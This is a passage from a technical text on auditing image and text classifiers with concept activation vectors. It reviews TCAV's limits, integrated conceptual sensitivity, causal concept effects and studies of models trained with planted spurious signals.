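Any fractional score must come from averaging over retrained CAVs. Aslam and colleagues trained 30 CAVs for "necktie" in an Inception network that distinguishes blond hair from other hair. In the last convolutional block, the SVM-based score for the class "not blond" averaged 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507. These figures are consistent with 16 CAVs scoring 1 and 14 scoring 0. Each CAV gave the same answer for all the portraits, so the average reflects disagreement among the CAVs and does not mean that neckties favoured "not blond" in 53% of the portraits.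 With the difference of means instead of an SVM, all 30 CAVs scored 1.

Pfau and colleagues found that scores moved steadily further from the neutral value in later layers, which they attribute to the rest of the network becoming more nearly linear. This weakens Kim and colleagues' interpretation of scores near the output as a sign of more direct influence. A concept that scores 0.7 in a middle layer and 1.0 in the last one may not have gained any influence in between.

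The result applies to logits. With several classes, the sign of a probability's derivative can still differ between inputs. If the classifier has a single yes-or-no output, converting the logit to a probability changes the sizes of the sensitivities but not their signs. The auditor also needs to check the architecture, since some networks have a non-linear step close to the output. One such network is RoBERTa-base, a language model that Aslam and colleagues used as a text classifier.

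### Small pushes and actual contributions

A sensitivity measures how the output would change if the concept were slightly stronger. An auditor often wants to know instead whether the concept already in the image produced the output. The two can differ widely when the output has levelled off, a problem called gradient saturation, which integrated gradients address for pixels.

Suppose $t$ measures how much of the tag direction a film has, with 1 for a tagged film and 0 for an untagged one. Suppose also that everything else in the film is neutral and the probability of "severe" is $\sigma(8t)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability. The slope of this probability with respect to $t$ is $8\,\sigma(8t)\,(1 - \sigma(8t))$.

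| Film | Probability of "severe" | Sensitivity of the probability | Probability due to the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged ($t = 1$) | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.4997 |
| Untagged ($t = 0$) | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The tag determined the first film's grade, yet that film's sensitivity is almost zero. The second film has no tag, and its sensitivity is hundreds of times larger. Both sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 1. Saturation therefore distorts the mean size of the sensitivities more than the count of their signs, until the slope becomes so flat that its sign is noise. Differentiating the logit, $8t$, would remove the problem here because its slope is 8 for both films, but in a real network the steps before the logit can also level off.

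Pfau and colleagues tested whether TCAV's sensitivities match real effects on individual images. They trained a network on tissue images after increasing the contrast of the cancerous ones, so that contrast became a spurious cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between these prediction changes and TCAV's sensitivities was −0.09, no better than chance. When they instead took a fixed-length step along the CAV and measured the change in predicted probability, the correlation was 0.85.

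They conclude that the gradient is too crude an approximation, but their other results suggest an additional cause. With a step 100 times shorter, their method still ordered 81% of image pairs correctly, compared with 94% for the longer step. The average change in probability also shrank about a hundredfold, as it would if the gradient were a good approximation. The choice of output may matter more, since their method and the contrast test both measure probabilities. The layer also mattered, as TCAV ordered 45% of pairs correctly in the earliest layer they tried and about 70% in the later ones. Whatever the cause, an auditor should not quote a film's sensitivity as the tag's effect on its grade.

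### The coloured bars

Schrouff and colleagues' bar classifier is the clearest case of a sound CAV with a misleading score. It told horizontal bars from vertical ones with 100% accuracy in testing, yet the irrelevant concept "colour" had a significant score in two of its three layers.

Changing only the colour of the bar changed the network's output by an average of 0.0011 over the test set, or about a tenth of a percentage point, which confirmed that the network did not rely on colour. Linear classifiers could still recognise the colour perfectly from the activations of every layer.

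The scores for colour were significant even after correction for the number of layers and concepts. A network's gradient is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to a direction that its activations encode. If the gradient's component along that direction is small but has the same sign for most images, the score still approaches 0 or 1.

In this experiment, irrelevant concepts typically scored close to 0 or 1, not the 0.5 one might expect, and their scores flipped when the researchers retrained the CAV on a new sample. Pahde and colleagues measure sensitivity by the distance from 0.5, which would make the classifier appear sensitive to these irrelevant concepts.

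To measure the consequences, Schrouff and colleagues trained a second network to predict colour. For each concept, they took its score in the network whose task depended on it and subtracted its highest score in the other network. The ideal difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two concepts and three layers gave six comparisons. In five, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1, and in the sixth, the difference was always 0. The sign count could not reliably distinguish a concept that determined the answer from one that had almost no effect on it.

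### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues propose Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which applies integrated gradients to a concept. Let $a = f_l(x)$ be the activations of one input, $a'$ a baseline in the same layer, and $h_k$ the part of the network that turns activations into the probability of class $k$. Then

$$\text{ICS}_C^k(a, a') = \bigl((a - a') \cdot v_C\bigr) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\bigl(a' + \alpha(a - a')\bigr) \cdot v_C \, d\alpha$$

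The first factor is the distance between the input and the baseline along the CAV. The integral is the average sensitivity along the path between them. Their product estimates how much of the change in probability came from movement in the concept's direction.

The formula becomes much simpler if the baseline is the input itself with a fixed amount $\lambda$ of the concept taken away, $a' = a - \lambda v_C$. The researchers call this the concept-forgetting baseline. The first factor is then $\lambda$, since the CAV has length 1. The path runs straight along the CAV, so the average slope is the total rise divided by the distance, $(h_k(a) - h_k(a'))/\lambda$. Multiplying the two gives

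$$\text{ICS}_C^k(a, a') = h_k(a) - h_k(a')$$

The auditor subtracts some of the tag direction from a film's activations, runs the rest of the network, and records how far the probability of "severe" falls. This needs no gradients, whereas other baselines used about 50 gradient calculations per image.

Each input gets its own score, and the global score is the average of these scores over a class. Unlike the sign count, this average reflects the size of each score, and it is in units of probability. Inputs with opposite effects can still cancel out in the average.

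#### Results

In the orientation network, the local scores for colour were close to 0, while those for orientation were close to +0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. The researchers also repeated the comparison between the two networks. With a black image as the baseline, the median differences were between 0.33 and 0.56, and every 95% interval lay above 0.25. ICS thus separated the relevant concept from the irrelevant one in all six comparisons.

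The researchers then pasted photographs of objects onto unrelated scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. In the last layer of ResNet50, the differences for six concepts were between 0.73 and 0.92 with the concept-forgetting baseline. In an early layer, five of the six intervals included zero. The sign count did better in that layer for "bedroom", with a difference of 0.55, close to the ideal. The researchers suspect that CAVs scatter more in early layers because those layers have more activations. Adding flipped and recoloured copies to the concept sets improved ICS in most layers.

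In the user study, people given both local and global scores predicted the network's answers best, and they also agreed with one another more. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 for their predictions, compared with 0.35 for people without explanations and 0.28 for people with global scores alone. The benefit was mostly on images that the network had classified correctly, where their accuracy was 84%, compared with 66% for people without explanations. On the 11 images that the network had misclassified, the rise from 68% to 74% was not significant, which is a drawback for auditors, who are mostly looking for mistakes.

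#### Dependence on the baseline

The choice of baseline can change both the size of ICS scores and the ranking of concepts. For the last layer of ResNet50, these are the median differences between the network that needed the concept and the one that did not:

| Concept | Concept-forgetting, $\lambda = 100$ | Black image | Most uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
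| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

"Bamboo forest" ranks first with two of the baselines and last with the third. A baseline that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral to the network. For example, the orientation network classified a blank white image as "vertical" with 100% confidence.

The score also depends on the amount $\lambda$. In the example with $\sigma(8t)$, removing the whole tag ($\lambda = 1$) gives the tagged film a score of 0.50. Removing half of it gives only 0.02, because the output is still on the flat part of the curve. The untagged film also scores 0.50 with $\lambda = 1$, since the formula subtracts a tag that the film doesn't have. With a fixed $\lambda$, the auditor therefore needs to check that the concept was present before concluding that it produced the output.

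With a fixed baseline such as a black image, a positive ICS may mean that the concept's presence helped the class or that its absence did. Reversing the CAV changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product the same, so "striped" and "not striped" get identical scores. The sign of the ordinary sensitivity helps to distinguish the two cases.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that parts of the path where the output barely changes can still contribute substantially to the attributions of integrated gradients. The concept-forgetting score avoids this problem because it depends only on the path's two end points.

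The later method by De Santis and colleagues also applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations and averages the local scores over a class. They found it matched the known answer in a controlled experiment better than TCAV did. Their method keeps only positive contributions, so it can't show that a concept counts against a class.

### What to report with the score

A TCAV score should come with the mean size of the sensitivities, their spread over the inputs, the layer, and the same figures for random CAVs. For the hospital tag and the "severe" logit, in one layer that the auditor chose in advance, a made-up report might look like this:

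| Statistic | Tag CAVs | Random CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score, average of 50 CAVs | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the score between CAVs | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Mean sensitivity, ignoring signs | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Range of the middle 90% of films | −0.10 to 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.12 |

The tag's typical effect is seven times that of a random direction, and the effect is reversed for about a tenth of the films. If the tag's mean size were 0.06, the same as the random direction's, a score of 0.90 would not justify calling the tag important. The report should also name the layer, because Nicolson and colleagues showed that a concept's CAVs in two layers can affect the network differently. An auditor who uses ICS should name the baseline too.

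The spread over films and the spread over CAVs need separate rows. Schnoor and colleagues warn that differences between inputs do not measure the uncertainty of the CAV. They divide each input's sensitivity by $\tau_i$, the standard deviation that this sensitivity would have if one retrained the CAV on new samples:

$$t_i = \frac{S_{C,k,l}(x_i)}{\tau_i}$$

A film with a sensitivity of 0.1 and a $\tau_i$ of 0.2 has a $t_i$ of 0.5, so its sign could easily change with the next CAV. An auditor could use a cut-off such as 2 to report how many films are clearly positive, clearly negative or undetermined. In a layer with only linear steps above it, every film has the same sensitivity to a given CAV, so the report should instead give the fraction of CAVs with a score of 1.

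## Deciding that a named concept is ill-learned

A concept score can show that a model reacts to the hospital tag, but deciding whether it should requires knowledge of the task. The tag is an easy case, since a piece of metal in the corner of a film has no bearing on the lungs. A portable scanner is harder, because hospitals use it for sicker patients, so it does predict severe disease. If a model relies on this cue, a hospital might accept it for deciding which patients to see first but should not accept it for grading the lungs.

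### Writing down what should matter

Before computing any scores, the auditor should write down which concepts ought to matter for the class and which ought not to. Otherwise almost any result is easy to explain away afterwards. For the X-ray grader and the class "severe", the list might look like this:

| Concept | Expected influence on "severe" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lung | Strong, positive | Doctors use it to judge severity |
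| Hospital tag | None | Unrelated to the lungs |
| Portable scanner | None | Predicts severity, but the task is to grade the lungs |
| Random films | None | Negative control |
| Typical severe films | Strong, positive | Positive control |

The auditor scores all of these in the same layers and compares each with random CAVs, checking both the signs and the sizes of the sensitivities. If random films appear to matter, or typical severe films don't, the set-up is faulty and the other scores mean little. If both controls give the expected results, a high score for the tag suggests that the model uses a concept it shouldn't, and a low score for fluid suggests that it ignores one it should use.

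In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) followed much the same procedure with a public classifier that labels online comments as toxic, insulting, threatening and so on. They expected negative sentiment to raise the outputs for "toxicity" and "insult", and neutral or positive sentiment to have no effect. To define each of five levels of sentiment, they inserted 100 adjectives into the sentence "They are …". Their controls were random tweets and sentences with a swear word, which the classifier was known to react to.

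| Concept | TCAV score, "toxicity" | TCAV score, "insult" |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Neutral, positive or very positive | 0 | 0 |
| Swear words | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Random tweets | 0 | 0 |

Random tweets scored 0 here instead of the usual 0.5, probably because each CAV was an average of concept texts, with no counterexamples for contrast. Such a vector also contains whatever all short texts have in common. These scores are therefore comparable with one another but not with ordinary TCAV scores.

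So far the classifier had behaved as expected. The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of seven groups, expecting the same pattern for each. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the scores stayed high even when the adjective was positive, so a sentence such as "Black people are wonderful" would tend to make the classifier rate a comment as more toxic. For disabled people, the scores stayed low even when the adjective was very negative. The classifier was wrongly treating the names of some groups as signs of toxicity and failing to detect hostility towards another, even though its developers had trained it to reduce bias against comments that mention such groups. The test covered only one sentence pattern, so other ways of expressing sentiment might give different results.

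### Aprons, ping-pong balls and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues looked for similar faults in two widely used image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the classes the networks predict. Many results were unsurprising, with red important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others confirmed the researchers' suspicions, including a link between "female" and "apron". One of the four racial categories they compared stood out for "ping-pong ball". Earlier researchers had noticed the link between ping-pong balls and race by looking at examples, and TCAV measured it.

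As with aprons and gender, it's hard to think of a use for the network in which the players' race should count. The apron finding also suggests that the network should miss more aprons when men wear them, which an auditor could check. Kim and colleagues did not report testing this. The prediction could fail because photographs of women differ from other photographs in more than gender. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that pictures collected to represent men or women inevitably carry information about age and race too.

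The score for "arms" in the class "dumbbell" is more debatable, because whether the concept is ill-learned depends only on the classifier's intended use. An arm isn't part of a dumbbell, but many photographs of dumbbells include one. Relying on arms does little harm when someone is sorting holiday and gym pictures. The same score could indicate a serious fault if a shop wants to count the dumbbells on a rack, because there are no arms in the picture.

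### Relevant concepts with the wrong weight

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy by published criteria, so it is easier to say in advance which concepts should matter. At grade 4, the most severe, the model that Kim and colleagues examined matched those criteria, with high scores for the relevant concepts and a low score for a concept with no diagnostic value. The diagnostic signs include scars from laser treatment. Like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, these scars are traces of treatment, but doctors consider them when grading, so relying on them is not necessarily a fault.

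At grade 1, small aneurysms typical of that grade scored high, as they should, but so did the type more common at grade 2, which the doctor wanted the model to give less weight. Kim and colleagues thought this was consistent with how often the model confused grade 1 with grade 2. They did not retrain the model, so it is unknown whether following the doctor's advice would have reduced the errors.

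The link between the score and the errors is less direct than it looks. A high score at grade 1 means that a step towards these aneurysms raises the grade 1 logit, which by itself would make the model choose grade 1 more often. To explain why it chose grade 2, the same step would have to raise the grade 2 logit even more. Suppose it raises the grade 1 logit by 0.2 and the grade 2 logit by 0.5. The sensitivity for grade 1 is positive, but the image moves towards grade 2. Lowering the influence on grade 1 alone would then make the over-grading worse. An auditor who wants to explain a confusion between two classes should compute the difference between their sensitivities:

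$$S_{C,2,l}(x) - S_{C,1,l}(x) = \bigl(\nabla h_{l,2}(f_l(x)) - \nabla h_{l,1}(f_l(x))\bigr) \cdot v_C^l$$

If this is positive for most of the grade 1 images that the model over-graded, the aneurysms are a plausible cause of the error.

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, found a similar pattern in another network. Microaneurysms ranked highest at grade 1, where they should be the only abnormality under the criteria. At grade 2, however, the top concept was a type of abnormal small blood vessel that doctors mainly associate with grade 3. The researchers had balanced the other abnormalities between the examples and the counterexamples, so the CAV is less likely to have represented one of them. But they computed the scores in a single layer, and only one of their datasets had labels for these vessels. Neighbouring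 grades also look alike, so a sign of grade 3 may raise the logits of both grades. The high score at grade 2 is a reason to check how the model confuses the two grades, but it isn't enough to call the concept ill-learned.

A model can also let a relevant concept override everything else. Negative emotion is a useful sign of abusive language, but people also use negative words to condemn abuse or describe their own suffering. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, compared three abuse classifiers on the concept of describing a protected group with words of disgust or anger. Besides the TCAV score, they computed the average size of the positive sensitivities, counting negative ones as zero:

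$$\text{TCAV}_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max\bigl(0, S_C(x)\bigr)$$

As an independent check, the researchers used 280 test sentences containing the concept, half of them hateful and half objecting to hateful remarks. A classifier that relies only on the emotion would score both halves alike, so its accuracy would be 50%. Since people use these classifiers with different thresholds for what counts as abuse, they averaged the accuracy over all thresholds.

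| Classifier | TCAV score | TCAV-mag | TCAV-mag, random concept | Average accuracy on test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 59% |
| Jigsaw | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 60% |
| TweetEval | 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 50% |

The TCAV score is the same for Jigsaw and TweetEval, but TweetEval is the worst classifier by both the size of the sensitivities and the test sentences. For narrower concepts such as sadness and fear, TweetEval was again worst by both measures, but the measures ranked the other two classifiers in opposite orders. Jigsaw had larger sensitivities than Civil Comments for all four emotions tested, yet handled the test sentences better every time. The size-based score therefore seems able to identify a classifier that is clearly worse than the others, but not to rank models that are close together. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using it only to compare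 classifiers, and they warn that a good result doesn't mean a model is free of faults.

### A low score for a concept that should matter

When a concept that should matter gets a low score, the model may be ignoring it, but there are other explanations to rule out first.

The auditor may have chosen the wrong layer, which is one reason Nicolson and colleagues recommend making CAVs for several layers. The layer may also encode the concept in a way that no single direction captures. A classifier with a curved boundary can help reveal this.

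The concept examples may also be poor. In the toxicity study, for example, Nejadgholi and colleagues treated a mix of the very negative and very positive sentences as one concept. Adding one of these sentences to a random tweet raised the probability of "toxicity" by 0.11 on average, almost as much as adding a moderately negative sentence did (0.12). But the mixed concept had a TCAV score of only 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the moderately negative one. The very negative sentences had a large effect, but averaging them with the very positive ones hid it.

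Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, studied a concept that some models seemed to ignore. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a new kind of anti-Asian abuse appeared on social media. Some of it was explicit, with insults and swear words, and some was implicit, such as insisting on a name for the virus that blames a Chinese city. The researchers tested two classifiers trained on general abuse from before the pandemic and one trained on pandemic tweets about East Asia. The table gives the classifiers' TCAV scores for "abusive", using examples of implicit abuse from two collections.

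| Training data | Explicit abuse | Implicit abuse, first collection | Implicit abuse, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, before the pandemic | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Tweets, before the pandemic | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Tweets, during the pandemic | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The older classifiers' scores for implicit abuse did not differ significantly from their scores for random tweets. Poor examples are an unlikely explanation, since the same examples gave the third classifier high scores. An auditor can make this comparison whenever they have a second model known to use the concept.

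The classifiers' performance supports the same conclusion. On a test set in which only about 8% of the abuse was explicit, the older classifiers had AUCs of 0.64 and 0.69, while the classifier trained during the pandemic reached 0.94. On a set with mostly explicit abuse, the older ones did somewhat better, at 0.74 and 0.73. Their AUCs differ much less between the two test sets than concept scores of 0.96 and 0.00 would suggest, so the older classifiers probably detected some implicit abuse by other means.

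### Adding or removing the concept

The most direct way to confirm that a model relies on a concept is to change the concept in the inputs and count how many predictions change. The auditor could paste the hospital tag into 200 untagged films that the model grades as mild. Suppose the model now grades 60 of them as severe. Some of those changes may be due to the editing itself, so the auditor also pastes a plain grey square of the same size into the original films. If the model grades 8 of these as severe, the tag accounts for roughly 52 changed grades, or 26% of the films.

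Removing the tag from severe films is a separate test, and it may give a smaller number. A film that shows badly diseased lungs can still be classified as severe without the tag, even if the model gives the tag a lot of weight. The auditor should do both tests and record the changes in probability, because a concept can consistently shift the probability without changing the predicted class of many films.

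Adding a concept is easiest with text. When Nejadgholi and colleagues appended their sentiment sentences to random tweets, the very negative ones raised the probability of "toxicity" by 0.22 on average, while neutral and positive ones raised it by 0.01 at most. This agrees with the TCAV scores. For medical images, *Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented Concept Activation Vector* (2024) proposes adding a concept pattern to each image and measuring how much the activations change. This is less useful for confirming that the classifier relies on the concept, since activations can change without affecting the prediction.

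#### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average result of such a test as the causal concept effect:

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x) \mid do(C = 1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x) \mid do(C = 0)\bigr]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, such as the probability of "severe", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. $do(C = 1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the image and changes nothing else. This differs from selecting films that already have a tag. Tagged films come from the hospital with sicker patients, so their average output would be higher than that of untagged films even if the model ignored the tag.

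To compare the causal effect with TCAV scores, the researchers used images in which they could control the concept exactly. In the first set, a network classified bars as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour. In the second, it classified photographs as bathrooms or showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the picture. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class.

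| Images | Concept in first / second class | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Estimate from real images | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
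| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.94 |

In the first row, changing the colour made no difference to the output, yet the TCAV score was 0.76. Even when 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the network learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues blame the correlation between colour and class. There may be another reason, since the score was also misleading for Schrouff and colleagues' bars, where colour was independent of class. The true effect is a change in probability and the TCAV score is a share of images, so a score above the true effect isn't in itself an error, but it would be wrong to read 0.76 as a large effect.

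A model doesn't always rely on a concept that correlates with a class in its training data. The experiment used bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks tended to ignore the pasted object. An auditor should therefore be most suspicious of a spurious concept when the legitimate cues are hard to learn.

#### The difficulty of changing only one thing

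Pasting a tag is simple, but many concepts are hard to edit without changing something else. To measure the effect of gender on the class "doctor", one would have to replace every male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. Some concepts also exclude each other, so adding one means removing another.

Goyal and colleagues tried to get around this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and can generate new images from them. Their network also takes the class and the concept as inputs. One version generates pairs of images from the same code, one with the concept and one without. The other starts from a real image and generates a counterpart with the concept reversed, so an auditor could study a particular set of films, such as the ones the model got wrong. As the table shows, the generated pairs gave estimates close to the true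 effect, while the estimates from real images were often far too low.

The generator learns from the same biased data as the classifier, so it may make the same associations. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, using it to add a bicycle might also add a car. The researchers suggest two checks. The first treats the class label as the concept, which should have a large effect. On coloured digits, the measured effect was 0.152, close to the maximum of 0.2. The second uses a randomly assigned dummy concept, which should have no effect, and the result was 0.003. They say failing a check would mean the estimate is probably badly wrong, but passing both doesn't prove it is right.

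As with ICS, opposite effects can cancel out in the average, so the changes for individual images are worth keeping.

### Explaining the mistakes

An auditor can also start from the inputs that the model gets wrong and ask which concepts would have to change for it to get them right. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, do this with a bank of CAVs. They change the activations instead of the image, which avoids the problem of editing but makes the result depend on how well each CAV represents its concept. For a misclassified input $x$ with true class $y$, they look for the weights $w$ that minimise

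$$\mathcal{L}\Bigl(y,\; h_l\bigl(f_l(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde{v}_i\bigr)\Bigr) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2$$

The first term is small when the rest of the network, $h_l$, assigns the changed activations to the correct class. The vector $\tilde{v}_i$ is the CAV of concept $i$, scaled so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept found in the examples. The other two terms keep the weights small and most of them at zero, so that the explanation includes only a few concepts. A positive weight means adding the concept would help correct the mistake, and a negative weight means removing it would.

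Limits on the weights also prevent the method from adding a concept that is already in the image or removing one that is absent. Without these limits, it could attribute a mistake to a lack of water in a picture that shows a lake.

To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 animal classifiers, each with one deliberate flaw. In one, every training picture of a dog had snow in it, so the model tended to misclassify dogs without snow. For each classifier, they took 50 misclassified pictures and checked whether the method ranked the missing concept among the top three in a bank of about 170. It did in 95% of cases. A simpler version, which tries one concept at a time, did so in 91%. Ranking the concepts by their conceptual sensitivities put the right one in the top three in only 0.3% of cases, worse than random choice (2%). Abid and colleagues note that those sensitivities were meant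 to be counted over a class, not to diagnose single images.

The first of the two medical models tested with this method identified 114 skin conditions. For allergic contact dermatitis, its training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark skin. In 23 of 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the largest negative weights. Together with the shortage of training images, this is good reason to suspect a bias. But the model was right only 20% of the time overall, so skin colour can't be the main reason for its mistakes in general. The auditor would also want to know its accuracy for the same condition on lighter skin.

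The second model detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its training films all showed the chest from the front or back, but the researchers tested it on films from another hospital, some of them taken from the side. They picked 150 side views that the model had misclassified, and "lateral view" had the largest negative weight in all of them. The explanation is convincing, and a cardiologist would have expected it, but this problem differs from the hospital tag. The model could not have learned a wrong association with side views because it was not trained on any. An auditor would do better to record this as a gap in the training data than as an ill-learned concept.

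## Searching for undesired concepts nobody has named

A concept score covers only the concepts someone thought to test. An auditor who scores fluid, posture and the portable scanner learns nothing about the hospital tag. The conceptual counterfactuals of Abid and colleagues have the same limit, since they can attribute a mistake only to concepts in the concept bank.

A hidden fault might still show up indirectly, for instance as odd scores for the concepts that should matter. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building faults into models.

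### Models with a planted fault

They trained image classifiers to sort X-rays of children's hands into five bone-age categories, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and distinguish ten breeds of dog. In each faulty model's training data, they added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. For the hand X-rays, that class was "pre-puberty".

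To check that a model had learned to rely on the signal, they defined a spurious score. If $x^{+c}$ is image $x$ with signal $c$ added, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training, the score is

$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\bigl(\text{model predicts } j \text{ for } x^{+c} \,\big|\, \text{model does not predict } j \text{ for } x\bigr)$$

If 200 untagged hand X-rays are not classified as "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them into that class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. They left out models in between, so the experiment covers only strong reliance. Weaker reliance is probably harder to detect.

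They then compared the two kinds of model using three measures:

- The known signal detection measure compares a spurious model's explanation of an image containing the signal with the ideal explanation, which would highlight only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal models' explanations of images without the signal. This is the situation of an auditor who doesn't know about the signal. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's explanations look normal.
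- The false alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of images with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the normal model appears to rely on a signal it ignores.

The researchers measured the visual similarity of attribution maps on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. They read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives results for the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that passes only positive values back through the network.

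| Type of map | Known signal, tag | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Known signal, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted a visible tag fairly well but a blurred background poorly. They also tended to highlight the tag for models that did not use it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it.

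Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert someone who did not know about the tag. The cause-for-concern values support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. On their scale, 0.37 is only weak similarity, so the two models' maps of ordinary images did look different. But an auditor usually has no second model to compare, and two normal models might also produce different maps.

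### What the concept scores revealed

For TCAV, the researchers used six concepts that a radiologist would inspect to judge bone age: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist labelled 325 images for each concept, and the researchers trained each CAV 100 times. For dog breeds, the concepts included floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour. The researchers compared the scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution.

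When the tested concepts included the tag or the stripes, TCAV revealed that the faulty model relied on them. It did poorly on the blur even when the blur was a tested concept. It raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, because its scores for the normal models correctly showed that they did not rely on the signals.

When the researchers compared only the ordinary concepts, the test could not distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones for any of the three signals. This is expected, because a model can respond to the wrist in the usual direction and also respond to the tag, and the tag's influence doesn't enter the wrist's score. But they compared only a handful of concepts, and a longer list, or the sizes of the sensitivities, might have revealed a difference.

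### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or just the model's predictions. These are the median ratings:

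| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about the possible signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Their median was 2, compared with 4 for those who knew about the signals but saw no explanation.

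Among participants who knew nothing about the signals, all three kinds of explanation also lowered the median rating for the faulty model, from 4 to 3. Adebayo and colleagues reported these differences as statistically significant but judged that this group had not conclusively rejected the model, which is fair for a rating in the middle of the scale. The people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a median rating of 3, so those images did not help them tell the models apart.

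The median of 2 for TCAV is also less clear-cut than it looks. Telling people about the signals lowered their ratings of both the faulty model and the normal model by one point. The warning may have made them more critical in general instead of better at recognising the fault, and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to tell which.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown signal even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier. For each kind of planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 faulty and 70 normal models, then predicted whether explanations from the other 60 models came from a faulty one.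 Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

| Explanation | Flat shapes, planted square | 3D shapes, planted square |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.60 |

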